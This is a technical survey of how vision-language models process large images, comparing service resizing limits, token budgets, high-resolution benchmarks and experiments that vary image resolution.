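# Evaluating large multimodal models on high-resolution images: input resolution, small objects and grid-composed inputs

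## How an image reaches a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read scanned documents, operate computer screens, count stock on shelves and answer questions about satellite photographs. A model that also takes sound or video is usually called a large multimodal model. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers. The score is normally the share of questions a model answers correctly.

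Vision-language models are known to perform poorly on large images with small objects. Part of the cause is the software that converts an image file into input for the model. It has size limits, and it shrinks, splits or rejects images that exceed them.

### From file to answer

Nearly all current models process an image in the same steps. Software decodes the file, resizes the picture to dimensions that the model accepts, and cuts it into patches, small squares that commonly measure 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder also combines information across patches, so each list reflects some of what surrounds its patch. A projector, usually a small network of two layers, converts the encoder's output into the format that the language model uses for words, and often merges neighbouring patches. Each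 unit of the projector's output is called a visual token. The language model generates its answer from a single sequence of visual tokens and the words of the question, without access to the pixels themselves.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, is a convenient example because immanuelpeter has published its vision part separately in *Qwen3.8-27B Vision*. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, and the encoder represents it with 1,152 numbers. The projector joins the numbers for a two-by-two block of patches into one list of 4,608 and maps that list to the 5,120 numbers that the language model takes as input. One visual token therefore represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

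Patch size alone changes how many visual tokens an image becomes. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 by 896 pixel image becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which uses 14-pixel patches, and 784 in the later Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel patches. Both models merge each group of four patches into one token.

Tokens require computation, and users pay for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so the largest image it accepts without shrinking costs about two cents. Developers therefore set a token budget, the maximum number of visual tokens a model or service allows per image. A larger budget allows a sharper image, but because tokens cover area, an object's width grows at most with the square root of the budget. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) point out in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that doubling the budget makes each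 object at most 41% wider.

### Fixed size, tiles and native resolution

Models differ most in how they fit a picture to the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an academic model from 2023, takes the oldest approach and feeds in every picture at one fixed size, 336 by 336 pixels. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as connecting a language model directly to CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder with 14-pixel patches. Each picture therefore becomes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 tokens, whatever its original size. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same count for a 336-pixel view. DeepStack, a later design, kept the 336-pixel overview and added crops of the same size from a 672-pixel version of the picture. The crops supply four times as many tokens as the overview.

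InternVL, a family of open models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds on the idea of adding crops with dynamic tiling, which adapts the crops to the picture. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The software looks for a grid of at most twelve cells whose proportions match the picture's, and considers the picture's area only to break ties. It resizes the picture to fill the grid and cuts it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, each represented by 256 visual tokens. InternVL3 also receives a thumbnail, a small copy of the whole picture that shows how the tiles fit together.

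Under this rule, every photograph with 4:3 proportions becomes 1,792 by 1,344 pixels, because four by three is the only grid of up to twelve tiles with that shape. The software enlarges a 400-pixel snapshot to that size and shrinks a 48-megapixel photo to it. Size matters more for square pictures, which fit grids of one, four or nine tiles equally well. When Zhao and colleagues raised the size of their test pictures from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of the questions.

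Qwen-VL models process images at native resolution up to a limit. Their encoder accepts a patch grid of almost any shape, so below that limit the software only rounds the image's dimensions to fit whole tokens. Token counts therefore follow pixel counts closely. Over the same range from 224 to 2,048 pixels, Zhao and colleagues found that token counts grew by a factor of between 34 and 88 for the Qwen models, while the median factor for InternVL was 1.22. An experiment that enlarges the same picture thus tests quite different things in the two families.

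The designs also differ in the position information they give the language model for each visual token. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* that the Qwen models label each token with its row and column, whereas InternVL3 only numbers its tokens in sequence.

### Four meanings of "high resolution"

Papers and product pages use "high resolution" for at least four quantities, and these can move independently.

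The source image is the original file, and benchmark creators usually advertise its pixel count. The received image is what the encoder gets after the user and the service have finished resizing. Ge and colleagues base their study on this distinction. They reconstruct the received image exactly from each model's own preprocessing code and report the loss as a ratio of pixel counts. This ratio is larger than the ratio of side lengths. For example, a received image with 1/17 as many pixels as its source is still about a quarter as long on each side.

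A larger source image doesn't always give the model a larger image to work with. Claude's current models reduce both a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo and an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel photo to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. If both photos show the same scene with the same framing, the only benefit of the better camera is whatever extra sharpness survives the reduction.

The number of visual tokens depends on the model as well as the image's resolution, because a token covers a different area in different models. At the same resolution, the 896-pixel picture above produces almost a quarter fewer tokens in a later generation of Qwen than in an earlier one.

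Finally, an image's real detail depends on what the camera captured, such as whether it resolved the letters on a number plate. A photograph can have 48 million pixels and still be too blurred to show them. Upsampling, which enlarges an image by interpolating between existing pixels, raises the pixel count and usually the token count. However, Shi and colleagues prove that interpolating the image sent to the model adds no information about the objects in it. A crop from the source image can add information, because the source may hold detail that resizing removed. The proof does not cover accuracy, so a model may still read an enlarged image better than a small one.

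### The limits of the main services

Most users access the strongest models through an online service, which applies its own resizing rules without showing the resized image. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these rules for seven models from four vendors and compared the token counts the rules predict with those the services reported. The counts matched for every generated test image that a service accepted. The rules also match the vendors' documentation on nearly every point it covers.

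Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input, gives two limits for Claude 4.7 and later models: 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens. The limits for older models are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The service shrinks an image until it satisfies both limits, and Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns that the token limit nearly always determines the final size. For example, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the older side limit but needs 2,145 tokens, so an older model receives it at 924 by 1,307. Developers can choose to receive an error message instead of having the image shrunk silently. The service always rejects images larger than 8,000 pixels on either side.

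Google's Gemini models use a token count instead of a pixel limit. Google's *Media resolution* lists four levels for images: low (about 280 tokens), medium (about 560), high (about 1,120) and ultra high (about 2,240). The default matches the high level. Shi and colleagues treat Gemini as mapping every image to one square grid, but Vohra and Xu found that the grid follows the image's shape, with 38 by 28 tokens for a 4:3 image at the high level. In both accounts, the number of tokens barely depends on the size of the file.

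Google does not publish how many pixels a Gemini token covers. Vohra and Xu estimated it from the smallest printed text that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read on canvases of different sizes. The model behaved as if large images were shrunk to roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side at the default level, so that each token covers a square 60 to 70 pixels wide. They caution that these figures may be too high. Even so, a default Gemini image seems to keep about as many pixels as a Claude image that uses more than four times as many tokens, so token counts are a poor way to compare sharpness across vendors.

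OpenAI measures image size in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. According to its guide, GPT-6 Astra by default keeps an image at full size and rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches, while the "high" setting shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches. The guide does not cover GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models in Vohra and Xu's study, but the study measured the same behaviour, with rejections for exactly those images that exceeded 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which is rejected because it needs 35,344 patches. An 8K frame of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels also exceeds the limit, at 32,400 patches.

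Of the models that shrink images by default, Qwen3.8-27B allows the largest images before doing so. Its host shrinks an image only above 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels each, or 16,777,216 pixels in total. The settings file of the older Qwen3-VL-8B, which cdreetz reposted as *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct / preprocessor_config.json*, has exactly the same pixel limit. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* gives a matching limit of up to 16 million pixels per image for most of the company's hosted models.

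### A 20-pixel car in a drone photo

Vohra and Xu open with an example of how these rules affect a single object. A drone photographs a car park at 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, and a user asks for the colour of a car that is 20 pixels wide in the file.

For Claude, the full photo would need 286 columns and 215 rows of tokens, or 61,490 tokens, almost thirteen times the limit. The largest version that fits with the same proportions is 2,212 by 1,659 pixels (79 by 60 tokens), which is 27.65% of the original width. At that size, the car is 5.5 pixels wide, about a fifth of the width of one token. The original photo is also exactly 8,000 pixels wide, the maximum allowed, so a slightly wider one would have produced an error.

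At OpenAI's default setting, the photo needs 250 by 188 patches, or 47,000 in total, and the service returns an error instead of an answer. The table applies each service's rule to the same photo. The Gemini rows use Vohra and Xu's estimates for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the other rows use published or measured limits.

| Service and setting | Limit per image | Received image | Width of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
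| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 × 1,659 px | 5.5 px |
| Older Claude models | 1,568 px and 1,568 tokens | about 1,270 × 952 px | 3.2 px |
| Gemini, low | 280 tokens | about 1,300 px wide | about 3 px |
| Gemini, medium | 560 tokens | about 1,700 px wide | about 4 px |
| Gemini, high (default) | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 to 2,600 px wide | about 6 px |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | about 3,100 to 3,400 px wide | about 8 px |
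| OpenAI, default | 30,000 patches, else rejection | none | no answer |
| OpenAI, high | 2,500 patches | 1,824 × 1,368 px | 4.6 px |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | 4,704 × 3,520 px | 11.8 px |

A user who knows the OpenAI rule can preserve more detail than any row in the table shows by resizing the photo before sending it. A copy at 6,400 by 4,800 pixels needs exactly 30,000 patches, so the service accepts it without shrinking it further, and the car is still 16 pixels wide. Cutting the original photo into tiles instead would keep the car at its full width of 20 pixels.

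The rules also differ between models from the same company. According to OpenAI's tables, the default for GPT-5.4 would shrink the drone photo to 1,824 by 1,368 pixels and leave the car under 5 pixels wide. The default for GPT-5.5 allows 10,000 patches, which leaves the car about 9 pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these models, rejects the file.

A wrong answer about a car in a photograph counts the same in a benchmark score whether the model misread the car, the service shrank the image until the car was unrecognizable, or the request failed. Testers can therefore use scores on the same large photographs to compare two models only if they also know which image each model received.

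## Benchmarks made from large photographs and scans

Researchers who test models on large images mostly reuse a few published question sets. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) introduced the oldest of the main sets, V\*Bench, made from crowded photographs, to show that the models of the time could not search a scene for a small detail. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced HR-Bench, which uses much larger images, and *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a far longer and more varied test. *HRScene* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 existing datasets, with subjects from lung tissue to galaxies, into one benchmark and added two synthetic tests.

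| Benchmark | Images | Questions | Question writers | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 191 photographs, on average 2,246 × 1,582 px | 191 | People | 2 or 4 |
| HR-Bench | 200 images, each in a 4K and an 8K version | 200 per version | GPT-4o, with human checks | 4, in four different orders |
| MME-RealWorld | 13,366 images, on average about 2,000 × 1,500 px | 29,429 | People | 5, including "not in the image" |
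| HRScene, real-world part | 7,068 images, from 1,024 × 1,024 to 35,503 × 26,627 px | 7,068 | Mostly the makers of the source datasets | About 5 on average |

### How large the images are

Wu and Xie took the V\*Bench photographs from SA-1B, a public collection of high-resolution pictures. In 2023, LLaVA-1.5, with its fixed input of 336 pixels, received an average V\*Bench photograph at 15% of its original width. Size limits have risen since then. Claude 4.7 and later models have a limit of 4,784 visual tokens. The same photograph needs 4,617 (81 by 57), and an average MME-RealWorld image needs 3,888. The service shrinks neither, so resizing would not explain why one of these models missed an object in a typical V\*Bench photograph.

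HR-Bench images still exceed many models' input limits. Wang, Ding and colleagues collected them from the internet and from DIV8K, a public set of very large photographs. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger versions, labelled "8K", average 5,727 by 4,430 pixels, which is somewhat smaller than the label suggests. Claude would receive an image of that size at about 38% of its original width.

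The same paper, which introduced the newer benchmark TreeBench, criticises V\*Bench for using pictures from COCO, a photo collection common in training data, which would mean that models might have seen the test images before. However, Wu and Xie name SA-1B, which TreeBench also draws on, as the source of the test images. They used COCO to train their own system.

HRScene has the widest range of image sizes, from aerial photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which even the older Claude models accept without shrinking, to outdoor crowd scenes of up to 945 million pixels. Seven of its 25 datasets come from the other three benchmarks: one from V\*Bench, one from HR-Bench and five from MME-RealWorld. When a model does well on HRScene and on those three, the results agree partly because the benchmarks share questions.

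Some satellite images in MME-RealWorld are as large as 139 megabytes, but commercial services in 2024 accepted uploads of only 5 to 20 megabytes, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compressed the largest images for those services. They list this compression as one possible reason why GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read street text well but fell behind open models on satellite images.

### Who writes the questions, and how small the targets are

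V\*Bench has 115 questions about an attribute of one object, such as its colour or material, and 76 about the relative position of two objects. People chose the photographs and wrote the questions, and tried to avoid questions that a model could answer by guessing without finding the object.

HR-Bench divides its questions similarly. Its 100 single-instance questions concern a single object, piece of text or marked region. Its 100 cross-instance questions require the model to combine information from several places. For example, the model may have to compare the positions of two objects, read a chart, or decide whether two points on a map lie in the same country.

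The HR-Bench paper gives two accounts of who wrote these questions. According to the main text, human annotators wrote them. The appendix describes a semi-automatic process in which people drew boxes around objects, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from the cropped boxes, and experts removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. The appendix account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

MME-RealWorld covers street text, satellite images, charts and tables, driving scenes and security-camera footage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues object to model-written questions in general, so 25 annotators and 7 specialists wrote and checked the benchmark by hand. The best models answered little more than half of its questions correctly, and the researchers argue that labels from such models would contain too many errors.

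The objection is weaker when the model that writes the question sees only a small part of the picture. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build its benchmark, ZoomBench. A strong model drafts a question and an answer from a crop, where the detail is easy to see. People then check the pair against both the crop and the full image, because a crop may contain one red sign while the full image contains three. The tested model is given the full image.

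Benchmark makers also use "small" loosely. In MME-RealWorld, the object in question can cover up to a tenth of the image, equivalent to a square about 550 pixels wide in an average image. TreeBench describes its targets as extremely small, but they cover 3.05% of the image on average, equivalent to a square about 325 pixels wide. Individual targets can be much smaller, but neither benchmark mainly tests objects like the 20-pixel car in the drone photo.

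HRScene keeps most of the labels from its source datasets. Ten graduate-level annotators revised eight of the 25 datasets, usually by adding wrong options to make the questions multiple choice. For questions with numerical answers, software generated the wrong options at random.

### Answer options and scoring

All four benchmarks use mainly multiple-choice questions, which makes the results easy to check but lets every model earn some points by guessing. In V\*Bench, the attribute questions have four options and the position questions have only two, so random answers score 36%.

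Some models also favour a particular letter. In HR-Bench, the tester corrects for this by asking each question four times and moving every option along by one place each time, so the right answer appears once under each letter. The score is the average of the four rounds, and a model that always answers A gets exactly 25%. Each version's 200 questions become 800 entries, but the four entries for a question share the same image and text, so their statistical weight is closer to that of 200 questions than 800.

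MME-RealWorld has a fifth answer option, E, for cases where the object is not in the image. E is correct for at most 5% of the questions, but nearly all models chose it much more often, especially the larger ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to see objects that were there. They also suggest that commercial models may prefer E as the cautious answer. The score can't show which explanation is right, because a model that picks E when it can't find an object is marked wrong just like one that picks the wrong colour.

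### Why the 4K and 8K scores of HR-Bench differ

HR-Bench uses the same questions at 4K and at 8K. Wang, Ding and colleagues made the 4K images by cropping the 8K ones around the objects the questions are about, rather than shrinking them. An object that is 100 pixels wide in the 8K image is still 100 pixels wide in the 4K image, with less of its surroundings visible, so comparing the two versions is not a controlled test of resolution.

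Cropping makes the object larger in the model's input whenever the model has to shrink the image. LLaVA-1.5 would receive the 100-pixel object at about 5.9 pixels from an average-sized 8K image and about 8.4 pixels from an average 4K crop. Cropping also leaves the model less to search. The average crop has only 56% as many pixels as the average full image, so some of the clutter and look-alikes disappear.

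The problem remains for models with high pixel limits. Qwen3.8-27B accepts up to 16.8 million pixels, so it would receive an average 4K crop at full size and an average 8K image scaled to 81% of its original width. The object would still be somewhat larger in the crop and have less around it.

At launch, InternVL2-76B, the best open model on the test, scored 71.0% at 4K and 61.4% at 8K. This drop of nearly ten points is the joint effect of a smaller received object and a larger scene, though such figures are often quoted as the effect of high resolution. Most of the drop came from the single-instance questions, where the model fell from 82.0% to 69.0%. GPT-4o lost eight points on those questions and gained one on the cross-instance questions, so its difficulty with maps, charts and positions plausibly had little to do with how clearly they appeared in its input.

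A pilot experiment in the same paper has the same weakness. Wang, Ding and colleagues cropped the images to several sizes around the relevant objects and tested four models on the crops. Accuracy fell as the crops grew, which they attributed to detail lost in downsampling. Downsampling is very likely part of the cause, particularly for the models with a small fixed input. To isolate its effect, they would have had to shrink the full picture while keeping its content unchanged.

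### What people score on the same questions

Wu and Xie report that people answered 98.95% of the questions in V\*Bench correctly, or all but two of 191. This human baseline shows that the questions are clear and the answers are visible in the source images.

The human scores for HR-Bench are harder to interpret. People scored 82.0% at 4K and 86.8% at 8K, even though the 4K images are crops that should have made the objects easier to find. No model that was clearly above chance did better at 8K. *HRScene* includes a sample of HR-Bench questions from both versions, and its supplement reports that annotators scored 96% on them. If that is closer to what careful people can do, the original human baseline is about ten points too low.

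Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report an overall HRScene score of 64.72% for people and an average of 49.68% for 28 models. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 61.85%, apparently within three points of human performance. The human score comes from 750 questions, 30 from each dataset.

In the medical category, people scored 23.81%, well below the models' average of 36.64%. On lung tissue, where the task is to choose among seven diagnoses, people got 14.00% according to the supplement, while random guessing gets 14.29% and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 46.89%. On X-rays and CT scans, people got 33.33%, exactly the chance rate. The annotators evidently lacked the training to read these images, so their score doesn't show whether the detail was visible. A pathologist would provide a meaningful baseline.

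Outside medicine, people also scored lower than some models. They scored 57% on recognising the style of a painting, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.4%. On reading street text, they scored 68% and GPT-4o scored 76.89%. They scored 20% on counting waterfowl in aerial photographs, slightly below chance. They may have lacked the art history knowledge to recognise painting styles, and they probably lacked the patience for the other two tasks. Each dataset had 30 questions, so a single answer moves the human score by more than three points.

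By contrast, people scored 87% on satellite images, against 54.19% for the best model, and answered every V\*Bench question in the sample correctly. An overall average combines these results with the medical ones, where people were only guessing.

The published human and model averages are also not comparable, because the human figure is the plain mean of the eight category scores, while the model figures count every sample equally. If the human average also counted every sample equally, it would be about 68.7%, and people's lead over Qwen2-VL-72B would grow from 2.9 points to 6.9. If the medical images were left out as well, people would score about 72% and the average model about 51%.

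### Checking the evidence as well as the answer

A model can pick the right option without having found the object. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, argues that MME-RealWorld and similar tests made the images harder but still judge models almost entirely by the final answer, so high accuracy may not show whether the answer is based on the necessary part of the image.

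TreeBench deals with this by recording where the evidence is. Each of its 405 questions comes with boxes around the target objects. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted candidate questions, and eight specialists edited or replaced them. If a tested model reports the regions it relied on, the tester can compare its boxes with the true ones using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, expressed as a percentage.

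The box scores can distinguish models with similar answer accuracy. DeepEyes-7B and Pixel-Reasoner-7B, two open models that examine image regions while they reason, answered 37.5% and 39.0% of the questions correctly, but their boxes overlapped the true boxes by an average of 30.0% and 35.7%. The method works only for models that disclose their boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues could not apply it to o3 because OpenAI does not release that model's reasoning.

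The best score on TreeBench at launch was 54.8%, from o3. The small targets explain only part of this low score. On the five types of question that mainly require finding and recognising something, o3 scored between 65% and 79%. It scored 22.4% on questions that require taking another viewpoint, such as which side of a person an object is on from that person's perspective. A model could get these wrong even if it saw both the person and the object clearly.

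ZoomBench tests a model on each of its 845 questions twice, once with the full image and once with the crop that contains the evidence. The questions cover counting, text, colour, structure, material and identification, and are either multiple-choice or open-answer. Wei and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the zooming gap. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 50.0% on the full images and 71.1% on the crops.

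The crop score is useful as a rough ceiling, because better search won't help a model that can't answer from the crop. Counting is the clearest example, as the eight models averaged only 55.9% on it even with the crop. The gap between full-image and crop scores has mixed causes, as in HR-Bench, because a crop removes the surroundings and may also avoid shrinking. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models failing to attend to the right place. That explanation fits models that receive the full image at its original size, but it is less certain for commercial services that resize it.

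### Satellite images and other very large files

Satellite and aerial images are the most natural test of very large inputs, because one file can cover a whole district while the questions concern individual vehicles or buildings. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) introduced RSHR-Bench, which keeps such images at their native size, up to about 300 million pixels. Annotators labelled the images in two stages, with a review after the first. According to *UHR-BAT* (2026), the benchmark's creators also used strong language models to filter out questions that a model could guess, and people then verified the rest.

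Both commercial and open models scored low on RSHR-Bench throughout, which is unsurprising given the services' limits on image size. Claude images are limited to 3.75 million pixels, so a user has to shrink one of the largest RSHR-Bench images to about a ninth of its width to send it whole. A truck 60 pixels long in the original file would then be under 7 pixels long. Low scores under these conditions don't show whether the model could recognise the truck in a crop.

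*UR-Bench* (2026) combines very large images with multi-step questions, in which the model has to find one thing to know what to look for next, so missing an object early on makes every later step fail. It has four subsets, questions in several languages and graded difficulty levels. Its files range from several megabytes to over a gigabyte, and its scenes contain many more objects than those of V\*Bench or HR-Bench. Since an ordinary uncompressed colour image of 8,000 by 8,000 pixels takes only 192 megabytes, the largest UR-Bench files are almost certainly over Claude's limit of 8,000 pixels per side, and a tester has to decide how to cut or shrink them.

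### Scores since launch

Models now score much higher on the older benchmarks. The table compares the best general-purpose model at each benchmark's launch with four models that Wei and colleagues tested in early 2026 on full images, without zoom tools. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Best at launch | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 55.0 (GPT-4V) | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
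| HR-Bench 4K | 71.0 (InternVL2-76B) | 67.0 | 87.9 | 84.5 | 81.9 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 62.8 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 65.3 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 75.4 |
| MME-RealWorld, English | 59.0 (Qwen2-VL-7B, perception questions only) | 64.0 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| ZoomBench | 59.3 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 47.2 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 56.3 |

Newer generations of all four model families have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

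V\*Bench has the least room left for improvement. In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues reported a score of 95.7% for o3, which can crop and enlarge parts of an image as it reasons. That is about eight wrong answers, compared with two for people. Wei and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL with only 4 billion parameters that scored 92.7% by processing each photograph once, without zooming in.

HR-Bench 4K is nearly as saturated. Gemini 3 Flash has passed the original human score of 82.0%, though not the 96% that HRScene's annotators achieved on their sample. On HR-Bench 8K, it was within two points of the original human score. MME-RealWorld, ZoomBench and TreeBench had more room for improvement when last measured, and the satellite benchmarks probably have the most.

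Gains on a new benchmark can also depend on how its makers built it. Wei and colleagues used the same crop-based method to produce ZoomBench and the training data for their models. With that training, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 20.2 points on ZoomBench, 4.7 on V\*Bench and 5.5 on HR-Bench 4K. The gains on V\*Bench and HR-Bench 4K are better evidence of a general improvement because other groups built those tests, even though the model had less room to improve on them.

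Small differences near the top of V\*Bench mean little. Wang, Li and colleagues measured 74.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Wei and colleagues measured 78.5% for the same model. The difference is eight questions, which is also the total number o3 got wrong.

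## Changing the resolution of the same picture

A controlled test of resolution keeps the question and the picture the same and changes only the number of pixels. Comparing scores on the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because the versions also differ in content. Researchers change the number of pixels in three ways. Downsampling shrinks the picture and loses fine detail. Upsampling enlarges it without adding detail. Padding places the unchanged picture on a larger blank canvas, usually white.

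The table shows how each change affects a picture of 640 by 640 pixels that contains an object 64 pixels wide. The figures are for a model that takes images at native resolution and uses one visual token for each block of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Version | Received image | Visual tokens | Tokens across the object | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 640 × 640 px | 400 | 2 | Full |
| Downsampled to half | 320 × 320 px | 100 | 1 | Reduced |
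| Upsampled to double | 1,280 × 1,280 px | 1,600 | 4 | Full |
| Padded to double | 1,280 × 1,280 px | 1,600 | 2 | Full |

Upsampling and padding produce the same number of tokens, but only upsampling gives the object more of them. This comparison holds only while the image stays within the model's limits. Above the limit, the software shrinks the whole canvas, including the picture, so padding loses detail. With LLaVA-1.5's fixed input size, this happens at almost any canvas size. With InternVL, downsampling removes detail but mostly doesn't change the token count.

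### Shrinking the picture

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on downsampled pictures. They collected 1,200 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, all with pictures larger than 1,344 pixels in both width and height, and removed questions that GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 could both answer without the picture. They then shrank each picture to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side, and tested every model at each size.

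Accuracy rose steeply at first as resolution increased, then levelled off. Qwen2.5-VL scored 36.2% at 112 pixels, 56.5% at 560 and 59.9% at 1,344. GPT-4o improved less, from 42.3% at 112 pixels to 56.7% at 1,344.

These averages combine tasks that respond very differently to resolution. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each of six kinds of task. Across the full range of sizes, the line rises by about 2 percentage points for questions about the scene as a whole and by about 46 points for reading text. Text scores actually follow a curve, rising sharply once the letters become legible and then levelling off. For fine-grained perception and three kinds of reasoning, the lines rise only slightly. A benchmark's sensitivity to resolution therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions involve text.

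The study's main purpose was to measure stability. Absolute Continuous Error (ACE) adds up the absolute changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes. Dividing ACE by the model's average accuracy gives the Relative Continuous Error. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst ACE, 0.299. Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models trade stability for higher peak accuracy.

However, ACE also counts steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o 2.6's accuracy never fell as the pictures grew, and its ACE of 0.222 equals its total gain from the smallest size to the largest. GPT-4o has a better ACE, 0.157, mainly because it gained less. About four-fifths of Qwen2.5-VL's ACE is its overall gain of 23.7 points, and its largest single drop was 2.1 points, or about 25 of 1,200 questions. The supposed trade-off mostly reflects the fact that native-resolution models benefit more from larger pictures.

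Software can restore only part of the lost detail. Li and colleagues enlarged the 224-pixel pictures to 448 pixels with DiffIR, a generative model that fills in plausible detail. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.3%, compared with 53.2% for the real 448-pixel pictures.

In a smaller test, the useful image size also depended on the type of object. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) placed one object on a plain background in images of 336, 672 and 1,344 pixels. For simple drawn shapes, the gains mostly ended at 672 pixels. For photographed animals, Qwen2-VL kept improving, from 60% to 86% to 97%, while the other models levelled off or declined. The photographs showed only one zebra, one giraffe and one elephant in different positions, so this is weak evidence about photographs in general.

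### Adding pixels without adding detail

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, used upsampling and padding to find out why models fail on large images. They drew 200 questions at random from each of five benchmarks, which cover charts, mathematics and general visual questions. They enlarged the images to between 1.5 and 6 times their original size. The ten open models they tested, which they count as five families, were seven Qwen models from three generations, Llama 3.2, LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral. Software marked the simple answers, and GPT-5 nano marked the rest. Its marks matched those of human markers on over 97% of a sample of 500 answers.

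The study proposes three causes of failure:

- **Lost detail.** The software shrinks an image that exceeds the token budget.
- **Tokenization artefacts.** The same content can look different to the encoder when patch boundaries move, when each patch holds more or less detail than usual, or when the image has an unusual shape.
- **Attention dilution.** The language model spreads its attention over more tokens and gives less weight to the relevant ones.

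To measure how well a model keeps its correct answers, Schild and de Melo define the Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC). It uses only the questions that the model answered correctly at the original size. If Acc(1) to Acc(M) are the accuracies on those questions at M altered sizes, then

AUSC = [½(Acc(1) + Acc(2)) + … + ½(Acc(M−1) + Acc(M))] / (M − 1)

Suppose a model first answers 100 of 200 questions correctly. On those 100, it then scores 94%, 90% and 80% on three progressively larger canvases. The averages of neighbouring scores are 92% and 85%, and the mean of those two averages gives an AUSC of 0.885. A model that kept every correct answer would have an AUSC of 1.

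The Prediction Variance Score (PVS) is the share of a model's initially wrong answers that become correct after a given change. If the model initially gets 100 questions wrong and answers 18 of them correctly on the first canvas, the PVS for that canvas is 0.18.

The table gives the AUSC of the largest model tested in each Qwen generation and of the three other models.

| Model | Upsampled | Padded both ways, centred | Padded both ways, top left | Padded one way, centred | Padded one way, top left |
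|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.569 | 0.578 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.521 | 0.507 |

Pixtral kept more correct answers than any other model after upsampling, but fewer than any other after padding in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B's weakness was upsampling rather than padding. A ranking of models by "robustness to resolution" would therefore depend on which change the tester chose.

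### Why a long canvas does more harm than a large one

Padding a 600 by 600 pixel picture to three times its width makes a long, narrow canvas with three times the area. Padding it to three times its width and height gives nine times the area and about nine times as many tokens. If blank tokens were the main problem, the larger canvas should hurt performance more.

Schild and de Melo found the reverse. Padding in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10% and barely affected native-resolution models, whereas padding in one direction lowered it by 5% to 18%. They conclude that the models' position information is fragile. A long canvas combines row and column positions in ways that were rare in training, so the models handle them poorly.

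This is an argument by elimination, since the experiment did not alter the position information. Canvas shape can also affect how a model resizes or tiles the image. The effect varies widely between models. With centred pictures, one-way padding lowered AUSC by a further 19 points for Pixtral and 15 for Llama 3.2, but only 1.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5 did better with one-way padding. The result counts against attention dilution as the main cause of these losses, but it supports a general weakness on long images only in some models.

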